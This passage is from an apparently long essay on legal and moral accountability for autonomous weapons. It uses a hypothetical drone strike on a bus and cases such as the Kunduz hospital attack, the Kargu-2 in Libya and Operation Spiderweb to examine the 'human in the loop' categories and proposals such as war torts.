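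More recent legal writing still describes an accountability gap. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) distinguishes causing an attack from being legally responsible for it. Investigators might reconstruct every step from the programmer's code to the explosion and still be unable to show that anyone acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. According to the article, proving any of these will probably be especially difficult when the weapon has learned something unexpected, misread its sensors or malfunctioned.

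### A drone strikes a bus

Suppose a drone's software mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier on a road that army trucks also use, and the strike kills 20 passengers. The table shows how a war-crimes prosecution might proceed if only the person's role changes.

| Category | Who could face charges | What prosecutors would have to prove | Where the proof would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The operator who approved the strike | The operator knew that the vehicle was a civilian bus, or saw a serious risk that it was and approved the strike anyway | The operator believed the software's label |
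| On the loop | The supervisor who did not stop the strike, or the commander who arranged the supervision | The supervisor recognised the bus and chose not to act, or the commander knew that the supervision would not work and accepted the danger | The supervisor had too little time or information, and the commander thought the arrangement was adequate |
| Out of the loop | The commander who launched the drone | The commander wanted it to hit civilians, or knew of a serious risk and accepted it | The drone had passed its tests, and nobody had warned the commander |

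If a human in the loop approves an attack on a civilian bus, the best evidence of what the operator knew is probably a recording of the operator's screen. An operator who saw only a label and a score may honestly have believed that the bus was a troop carrier. But if the screen showed suitcases on the roof and children at the windows for half a minute, prosecutors could argue that the operator saw the danger to civilians and approved the attack anyway.

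An honest mistake by the operator would also protect the commander from a charge based on command responsibility, because the operator would have committed no crime for the commander to prevent. The first obstacle Human Rights Watch found for robots can therefore also arise with a human subordinate. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly, for instance for ordering operators to approve everything the software suggested.

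A human on the loop is responsible for failing to stop an unlawful attack only if they had a real chance to stop it. If the supervisor was watching 20 drones and had four seconds to stop the one that attacked, a court would have little reason to convict them. Investigators would instead ask why the commander had given one person 20 drones. A test report showing that supervisors missed half of the errors when watching that many drones would be strong evidence against a commander who had read it.

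With the human out of the loop, the case depends mainly on what the commander knew about the drone and the road. Suppose tests showed that the drone mistook one civilian vehicle in 50 for a military one, and the commander expected it to meet 100 civilian vehicles. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be about 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A commander who knew these figures could hardly call the deaths unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which bus the drone would hit. At an error rate of one in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.1 percent, and a court would probably treat the strike as an accident.

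Matthias did not think a statistical guarantee could settle who was responsible for a particular error. But figures like these can show what risk a commander accepted, which a prosecutor often needs to prove. Better testing would therefore make it easier to hold commanders responsible, and it would also make the drone safer.

The law gives commanders a reason not to ask for a drone's test results. According to Human Rights Watch, a superior isn't liable under command responsibility for carelessly failing to find something out unless they had already received alarming information. An army could close this loophole by requiring anyone who launches a drone to read and sign for its test results first.

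Heyns also suggested in 2013 that states could decide in advance who would be responsible for a weapon, install recorders, and review all the footage whenever the weapon killed someone. The incident reports required by the US Senate's draft defence bill would go to Congress and might never reach the victims. Recordings would help in all three versions of the bus case, because each depends on what a person saw or knew.

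### Answering for the choice to use the weapon

Many lawyers and soldiers reply that there is no gap, because the commander who chose to use the weapon remains answerable. On this view the drone is a tool, and a court should examine the decision to launch it, not the software's selection of the bus. This approach works well for a drone with known error rates. Sparrow objects that holding the commander answerable becomes less fair as weapons become more independent, because the commander controls less of what they do.

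But his comparison with child soldiers suggests an answer. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a commander controlled each shot a child fired, because using children under 15 to take part in fighting is itself a war crime. The International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga for recruiting and using such children. States could likewise make it a crime to launch a weapon whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The commander would then be guilty of something they had chosen to do. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons could be the basis for such a crime.

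Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. A general who volunteered for this has less reason to call the blame unfair than one who receives it unexpectedly. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, so the arrangement seems a better basis for dismissing the general than for imprisonment.

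Others would change the criminal law. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, has proposed "procurement responsibility" for the officials who acquire a weapon. Crootof opposes this and similar ideas because she regards them as ways of making negligence an international crime, and she thinks a criminal conviction should mark a moral wrong. Her objection is weaker if a careless official faces a lesser charge than a war crime, since many countries already punish drivers whose serious carelessness kills someone.

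### State responsibility and "war torts"

A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, so victims can have a claim even if no individual is guilty. The state must make full reparation, which may include compensation and an apology. Human Rights Watch accepted in 2015 that this responsibility would be relatively easy to assign for autonomous weapons. It focused on individual responsibility because it wanted to deter offenders and give victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person punished.

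Claims against states are hard to enforce, however. After the US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655, US courts barred the victims' heirs from suing because the case arose from combat. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the US disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting fault. Many victims of war have no government willing to pursue a case for years, as Iran did.

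A state owes reparation for what its machine did only if the state broke the law, and a strike can kill civilians without breaking it. If the army had taken every feasible precaution and the drone then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the state could argue that the strike on the bus was a lawful accident.

Crootof's proposal is meant to help victims when no one has committed a crime. Tort law deals with civil wrongs, such as injuries in a factory accident, and focuses more on compensation than punishment. She wants states to recognise "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state must pay even if nobody intended them. For autonomous weapons she favours strict liability, under which the bus passengers' families would have to show that the drone caused an unlawful injury, but not that anyone was careless.

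She argues that states are the right defendants because they choose the weapons, can insist on better designs and have the money to pay. They might also be more willing to accept a duty to pay than an accusation of crime. Many already compensate victims voluntarily. The United States, for example, paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007.

If strict liability applied only to autonomous weapons, an army might avoid it by adding an operator who approves every target without looking, because the drone would then no longer count as autonomous. A second article titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) avoids this problem by covering civilian harm from any kind of weapon and from lawful as well as unlawful acts. It would also cover the unforeseeable failure that killed the bus passengers. But the wider scheme would cost states much more, so they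 have more reason to reject it.

Human Rights Watch had already considered no-fault compensation in 2015 and rejected it as a substitute for accountability because it blames nobody. This is a fair objection to relying on war torts alone, but a weak reason to refuse them, since a family that will never see anyone convicted may still need the money.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which they called tracking and tracing. Neither condition requires a person to be in the loop.

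Tracking means the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The army in the bus example wants to attack troops and spare civilians, so a drone under its control should behave differently when the vehicle is a bus. A drone that can't tell the difference fails this condition even if an operator approves every strike.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for the outcome. Similarly, when a drunk driver is in no state to avoid a crash, people blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink, made while the driver still had control.

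Under tracing, an army could create a responsibility gap by dividing up knowledge. The engineers may know that a drone confuses buses with troop carriers, while the commander knows that buses use the road. If nobody knows both facts, nobody can foresee a strike on a bus. An operator in the loop who sees only a label can't foresee it either, but an officer who has studied both the test results and the traffic can, even if the drone later selects its target alone. The army could avoid the gap by requiring one named officer to know both facts before each launch.

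That would narrow the moral gap more than the criminal one. Crootof notes that a well-tested weapon may commit a serious violation even when a well-trained person made an informed decision to use it. Investigators could trace the strike to that person but would have no evidence of intent or recklessness.

### The operator as a "moral crumple zone"

Human Rights Watch was mainly worried that nobody would be held responsible, but people may also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may get the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

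An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so were the people who designed a system that depended on one person staying alert enough to notice its mistakes.

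If an on-the-loop drone hits a bus, the army can blame the supervisor for not pressing the override button. An in-the-loop operator is even more exposed to blame, because there is a record of the operator pressing "approve". Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007 with the example of a fighter pilot whose computer sorts radar signals into friends and enemies and shows them as icons. He asked whether the pilot is still responsible for a wrong attack if the icon was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes this question harder to answer.

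Keeping a person in the loop could make accountability worse if it gives the army someone to blame and a reason to stop investigating. A fair inquiry would examine what the operator could see, how much time they had, and who had set those conditions.

### The Kunduz hospital

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired 211 shells at a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The attack is a good test of whether human decisions secure accountability, because people made every important decision in it.

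The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized, a few hundred metres from the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites, and a radio fault kept headquarters from sending it to them. The aircraft then changed position to avoid a possible missile, and its sensors ended up pointing at an open field instead of the target. The crew looked nearby for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. The ground commander who authorised the attack could not see either building. Shortly before firing, the crew gave the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that they were on the list.

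The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining, but nobody faced criminal charges. Investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, said that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Crootof describes a broader test, under which recklessness can be enough. MSF asked for an independent investigation, which never took place.

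The people involved in the Kunduz attack were identifiable, but their mistakes were spread among the crew, the ground commander and headquarters. Prosecutors would have struggled to show that any one of them knew the building was a hospital. The armed forces were also judging their own members. Both difficulties would remain even if a treaty required a human in the loop.

The people involved could at least explain what they had seen and why they had fired. This allowed investigators to reconstruct the errors and commanders to discipline those who made them. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers administrative accountability of this general kind an overlooked part of the debate. The officers who test, approve and launch an out-of-the-loop weapon could also face it, but they could not explain why the weapon had misidentified a hospital as a military building. Investigators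 would have to find that out from its records.

The United States offered $6,000 for each person killed at Kunduz and $3,000 for each person injured. At that rate, payments for the 42 deaths would total $252,000. At the average rate paid for the Iranians who died on Flight 655, about $250,000 each, the total would be about $10.5 million, which is still small beside the US defence budget. For war torts to make commanders more careful, the payments may have to come from the budget of the unit or weapons programme responsible.

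## Whether a weapon can be assigned to one category

After an unlawful attack, investigators need to know how far a person was involved before they can decide whether to question an operator, a supervisor or the commander who launched the weapon. The three categories are meant to describe that involvement, but critics doubt that they always can. One weapon may have several modes, the word "select" is vague, people mean different things by "the loop", and armies seldom reveal how they used a weapon in a particular attack.

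### Weapons with several modes

The category of South Korea's border sentry gun, usually called the SGR-A1, seems to depend on its mode. It is a human-in-the-loop weapon when a soldier has to order it to fire. But Human Rights Watch quoted a statement in an engineering journal that the robot "does have an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision". In that mode, it would be a human-on-the-loop weapon if a soldier was watching and could switch it off in time, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon if nobody was.

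Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, sets out conflicting evidence on whether Samsung's sentry gun could fire without a human decision. In 2007 the head of the team that built it said that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, which suggests that the robot could make it. A university report for the US Navy's research office also described an autonomous function. But Samsung Techwin, the manufacturer, insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the "fire" button, and in 2010 its spokesman said the guns "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green concludes that outsiders can't be sure whether the gun had an automatic mode. He adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to one, given the bad press about killer robots on the border.

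Both accounts could be accurate if Samsung wrote software for automatic fire but delivered the guns with that function locked. The guns' category would then depend on a lock that someone could remove.

C-RAM, the land-based version of the Phalanx, has several modes. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that it can meet the US definition of a semi-autonomous, a supervised or an autonomous weapon, depending on how the crew uses it. He objects to the loop categories for the same reason. Sources also classify the Patriot differently, and each description fits one of its two modes. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) treats it as a human-in-the-loop weapon because an operator must press "Confirm", while The Cove lists it among weapons that people only start.

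A weapon's category can change with its crew's orders as well as its settings. Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security, however, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack it. The drone can therefore work with a human on the loop, but crews reportedly use it with a human in the loop. If a commander dropped this rule, or a programmer deleted the request for approval, the drone would look the same. An inspector could learn at most what the drone is able to do, not whether its crew must approve each attack.

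The 2012 definitions don't make clear which of these matters. Taken literally, they concern ability, since they define an out-of-the-loop weapon as one "capable of" attacking without human input. On that reading, a drone with an unused autonomous mode is out of the loop even if a person has approved every attack it has made. The UN experts' description of September 2026 also depends on what a system can do. The US directive takes a middle course by requiring senior review for a weapon that has an autonomous mode, whether or not anyone plans to use it.

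### What counts as selecting a target

Most definitions depend on who selects the target, but few explain what "select" means. In *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, Conn (2016) quotes Heather Roff, who researches these weapons, asking about the US definition, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

Detection and selection are easy to tell apart when a machine detects ten vehicles and picks one to attack, but much harder to separate when it attacks everything it detects. Velez-Green reports that Samsung programmed the Korean gun to treat any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy, because civilians can't get in. If the gun has an automatic mode, it would hardly be choosing in that mode, since it would fire at anyone it detected who didn't surrender. One could argue that the gun selects each person, or that its engineers selected everybody in the zone years earlier.

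Israel's Harpy raises the same difficulty over a much larger area. It can circle over a target area for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students. The drone needs that long because troops often switch off their radars to hide them. People choose the area and the kinds of radar signal to attack, and the drone dives on any matching radar it finds.

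Suppose a commander knows of one enemy radar on a hill and sends a Harpy drone to attack it. If a second radar of the same type comes on nearby, the drone may attack that one instead, even though the commander didn't know it existed. The order, the program and the drone are the same in both cases, so whether the commander selected the target depends on which crew switched on its radar.

The Harpy's manufacturer calls it "an autonomous weapon", and according to Just Security it arguably meets the US definition. Human Rights Watch treated it as a precursor to autonomous weapons that was under human control. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, told The Verge that experts have long disagreed about whether such drones are autonomous weapons, because the line between automated and autonomous has moved over the decades.

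Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but the group might not stay together. In an example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones' strikes were unlawful.

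In this example, a tank that drives at 30 km/h can travel 10 km during a 20-minute delay, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After a 2-minute delay it could be at most 1 km away, and the circle would cover about 3 square kilometres. The larger circle is far more likely to contain tanks from another unit, or a tank whose crew has surrendered.

If a scout drone had followed each tank as it drove off, somebody could say which tanks belonged to the group, and the commander's selection would still apply. Without that tracking, the swarm has only a description, such as "tanks in this area". Under the directive, a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific group, so the drones seem to have become an autonomous weapon on the way, although nobody changed them.

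### The firing loop and the wider loop

People also disagree about which decisions the loop includes. An article in The Conversation distinguishes the firing loop, in which someone or something selects a target and attacks it, from an earlier policy loop, in which someone sets the rules for what the weapon may attack. Diplomats often speak of a "wider loop" that includes these earlier decisions.

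A British training card for people who develop military AI, Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, illustrates the ambiguity with a missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to a particular part of the sky, turns on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the launch or only the missile's own search. Sharkey made a similar complaint in an article for ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, writing that "in-the-loop" could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for a mission.

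At the UN talks, the Netherlands argued that human control in the wider loop should count. According to The Strategist, the Dutch position is that a weapon can be under meaningful human control if people keep control of its targeting criteria. If it is also well designed and tested, an army could trust it on many missions to select and attack targets with nobody monitoring it, and it would need neither a "Confirm" nor an "Abort" button. Umbrello (2021) similarly argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* that the idea of a "fully autonomous" weapon ignores how armed forces plan operations and design their equipment.

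Whether a naval mine has a human in the loop depends on which loop is meant. Programmers decide which ships' sounds will set off the mine, and a commander decides where to lay it. After that, nobody approves the explosion or can stop it. People are therefore out of the firing loop but in the wider one. Unlike an ordinary mine, the US Navy's Captor mine, which dates from 1979, is a torpedo anchored to the seabed. It launches itself when its sensors confirm that a target of the right kind is in range.

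The Cove uses mines to argue against the third category, which it calls "frankly a bad definition". People design, program and place every weapon, so no weapon attacks "without any human input", the standard in Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition. This is correct as a literal reading, and Human Rights Watch should have specified input after activation. But a mine is still not similar to a rifle. Roff makes the opposing point that nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an aircraft has decided by itself to go to war, a scenario the British defence ministry calls the "empty hangar problem". People will always decide to use weapons, so if that decision is enough to put a human in the loop, every weapon has a human in the loop and the phrase can't distinguish one weapon from another.

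The control that the wider loop provides depends largely on how long ago people made their decisions. A ship's officers who set limits for one afternoon know roughly which vessels are nearby. Sailors who lay a mine in March can't know who will sail past in October, and the mine can't detect that a warship is now carrying refugees or that the war has ended. The Dutch argument is therefore reasonable for a short mission in a small area but weak for a weapon that stays active for months.

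The Strategist points out that a treaty requiring a human in the firing loop would in effect ban the Phalanx, C-RAM and naval mines unless it exempted them. States that own such weapons therefore have a good practical reason to prefer the wider loop.

A government can avoid most of this ambiguity by naming the decisions it means. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "critical" is somewhat open to interpretation, but the promise covers both the information a president receives and the orders that follow.

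### What happened in Libya

Even with agreed definitions, outsiders may not be able to find out what a weapon did. The best-known case concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of Libya's UN-backed government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down" the troops and their supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

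The panel's wording doesn't establish that robots hunted people by themselves, which several news outlets suggested might have happened for the first time. A drone that does not require a radio link may still have been using one, and the word "or" makes it unclear which aircraft made the attacks. The panel also did not state that an unsupervised drone had killed anyone. McDonald noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, so it is hard to attribute the casualties to any one weapon.

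According to the French site Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, war and the pandemic kept the panel's experts from travelling, so they relied mainly on testimony and social media. Without equipment to intercept radio signals, they could hardly have known whether an operator was in contact with the drones. A witness on the ground would not have known either. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who drew attention to the incident, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

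The manufacturer, STM, denied the report. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. STM's product page, *KARGU*, also says that the operator fully performs the strike. But at a 2025 arms fair, the company showed a video in which six Kargus detected a mock vehicle and a group of people, split up automatically and dived on both (STM, 2025). Güleryüz has also described a newer version, which homes in on radio signals, as "fully autonomous", according to STM.

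Neither announcement shows what the drones did in 2020, and an operator may have approved the attack in the video. But the announcements do show that a company can have reasons to play down a weapon's autonomy to critics and emphasise it to customers. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), is about equally sceptical of contractors' boasts and armies' denials. It adds that even taking a weapon apart may not show what it can do. The software might recognise different kinds of target by itself, or only follow an object that an operator had already picked.

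The evidence from Libya is good enough to suspect that a Kargu-2 attacked without an operator's approval, and not good enough to conclude it.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that whether the drones' users complied with the law matters more than whether the drones were autonomous. The troops were retreating, so some may have been wounded or trying to surrender, and it is illegal to attack such people with any weapon. Nasu is right that a victim's legal protection doesn't depend on the drone's category. But a prosecutor would still have to know whether an operator saw the victim, for the same reasons as in the case of the bus.

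### Operation Spiderweb

Much more is publicly known about Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025, because the attackers released videos and talked about it. They smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from containers near the bases. In Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), Vasyl Malyuk, head of Ukraine's security service, said each operator received "a specific plane" as a target. That would make the drones human-in-the-loop weapons.

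His own service, the SSU, gave a more complicated account on its official site, saying that the operation combined AI with manual control and that some drones switched to AI on a pre-planned route after losing their signal. The warhead then went off automatically when the drone reached its designated target. Just Security adds that the drones could identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras.

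Outside analysts read the evidence differently. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) identified the control program in the videos as ArduPilot, which can fly a drone between set points by itself and can connect it to a distant pilot over a mobile phone network. Janes thought operators had probably steered the drones by hand near the end. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* found that the drones' movements looked more like a machine's decisions than a person's. It also argued that their short range and the lack of operators nearby made manual control on the spot very unlikely. The argument from range is weak if the drones used the phone network, because the pilots could have been in Ukraine.

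The drones probably didn't all work in the same way, and some probably changed how they worked during the flight. If a drone lost its signal and continued towards the bomber assigned to its pilot, a person had still selected the target, but if it picked a different bomber because that one was easier to reach, the software had selected it. A video of the explosion wouldn't show whether a person or the software had selected the target.

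Janes could check other claims much better, such as the Ukrainian count of 41 aircraft hit. By matching videos with satellite images, it assessed that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged 2 and possibly damaged 8 more, or 22 at most. Satellite images can't show who chose the aircraft as targets.

Captured drones sometimes provide better evidence, but only that human control was absent. Some of Russia's V2U drones had no modems, which showed that no operator could have reached them in flight. Finding a modem would have proved little, because the crew might not have used it. Recordings from the control station could show that a person approved an attack, but the army that made the attack usually holds them.

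### Sharkey's levels and other ways to classify

Several writers would replace the three categories with a finer classification. Sharkey's five levels of human control split human-in-the-loop weapons into three groups, and his judgments of the three differ.

Sharkey considers it ideal for a person to deliberate about a target before starting any attack, as long as the person knows the situation around the target at the time and can still call the attack off. He would accept a list of targets from a program if the operator really weighs the options, but warns that people tend to take the top item when the program ranks them. He rejects having a person merely approve a target the program has selected. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with software for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which people who worked this way became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation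 was wrong.

Sharkey's scale makes clear which loop it concerns, because it is based on what a person knows and does during a specific attack. It helps less with weapons that have several modes, since a gun can switch between levels as easily as between categories. An outsider who can't tell whether anyone approved an attack is even less likely to know whether the operator chose the target from a list.

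Another approach is to classify each function of a weapon separately. Roff compiled a database of 284 weapons from the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany, and recorded about 20 variables for each, such as whether it could navigate, home, identify targets and fire. Most "smart" weapons could move and find targets by themselves, but few if any could set goals or make plans. Wyatt (2020), in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, also prefers to look at functions, because autonomy is a matter of degree and people remain involved at some stage.

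The table applies this approach to the weapons discussed above. People set the type of target in every case. Some entries are inferences from published descriptions.

| Weapon and how people use it | Who picks the particular target | Who starts the attack | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 on command | Soldier, after the software detects someone | Soldier | Yes, by not giving the order |
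| SGR-A1 in its reported automatic mode | Software | Software | Yes, if an operator is watching |
| C-RAM, firing unless vetoed | Software | Software | Yes, but with about half a second to decide |
| Altius, as crews reportedly use it | Operator, after the software finds a possible target | Operator | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Harpy | Software | Software | No |
| Naval mine | Mine | Mine | No |

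A list like this is more informative than a single label or score. The Strategist divides an attack into defining, selecting and engaging a target, and calls a weapon "two-thirds autonomous" if it does the last two by itself. C-RAM and a naval mine both get that score, although a crew can stop C-RAM and nobody can stop the mine.

A weapon's functions don't show where or for how long it operates, however. The Harpy and the mine have the same entries, but the Harpy searches for a few hours, while the mine may lie in a shipping lane for years. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would therefore classify each use of a weapon with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its tasks, and the "then" part specifies which of five levels of control, adapted from Sharkey's, the law should require.

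Under one such rule, an officer with a veto might be enough when a gun is defending a ship against missiles in open water. Another might require an officer to approve every shot when the same gun faces small boats near a fishing port. Such rules suit guns with several modes because they specify which mode the crew should use. But states would have to agree on a great many of them, and after more than ten years of talks they have barely agreed on a description of the weapons. A ship can also sail from open water towards the port during an engagement, so its officers would need to know when the second rule replaces the first.

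### In defence of the categories

Much of this criticism assumes that a weapon must stay in one category permanently. A defender can reply that the categories describe a way of using a weapon. A C-RAM crew uses it in only one way at any given moment, so it doesn't belong to three categories at once. The same reply applies to the Altius, the SGR-A1 and a Spiderweb drone that switched modes when its signal failed. It requires setting aside the 2012 phrase "capable of", which seems a minor concession.

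The reply works better for rules about using weapons than for rules about making or selling them. A drone leaves the factory with all its modes installed. The seller can't know which one the buyer will use, so a ban on production or export has to depend on what the weapon can do.

The categories are also easy to understand. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, credited *Losing Humanity* with sharpening a debate in which people had confused autonomous weapons with drones. A minister or a voter can ask whether a person has to approve the attack, can only stop it, or has no part in it, but few would remember 20 variables. Adding more positions around the loop doesn't help much either. The British training card also lists people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop, with a warning that some of these descriptions are useful only in combination.

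Some cases are clear even though others are doubtful. A pilot who watches a truck and fires at it is in the loop, and nobody is in the firing loop of a mine. This resolves part of the problem with "select". The scattered tanks are a hard case, but an attack on tanks that are still together is easy to classify, and so is an order to destroy any tank within 50 km.

Doubtful cases still matter in a treaty, because governments can define the categories to suit themselves. When China announced in 2018 that it supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they were active and that killed regardless of the target. Wyatt points out that this definition would exclude the Phalanx, which a person can override. An army could avoid such a ban by adding a stop button to its weapons. Negotiators therefore have to specify the limits of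 each category, including which loop they mean and how narrowly an operator must describe a target to have selected it.

The UN panel in Libya lacked evidence about the drones' radio links, so better wording would not have helped it. Every rule that depends on what an operator did is hard to check without such evidence, including rules based on Sharkey's levels or on separate functions. Limits on where an army may use a weapon are easier to check, because a witness can report that a drone attacked in a town without knowing whether it had an operator.
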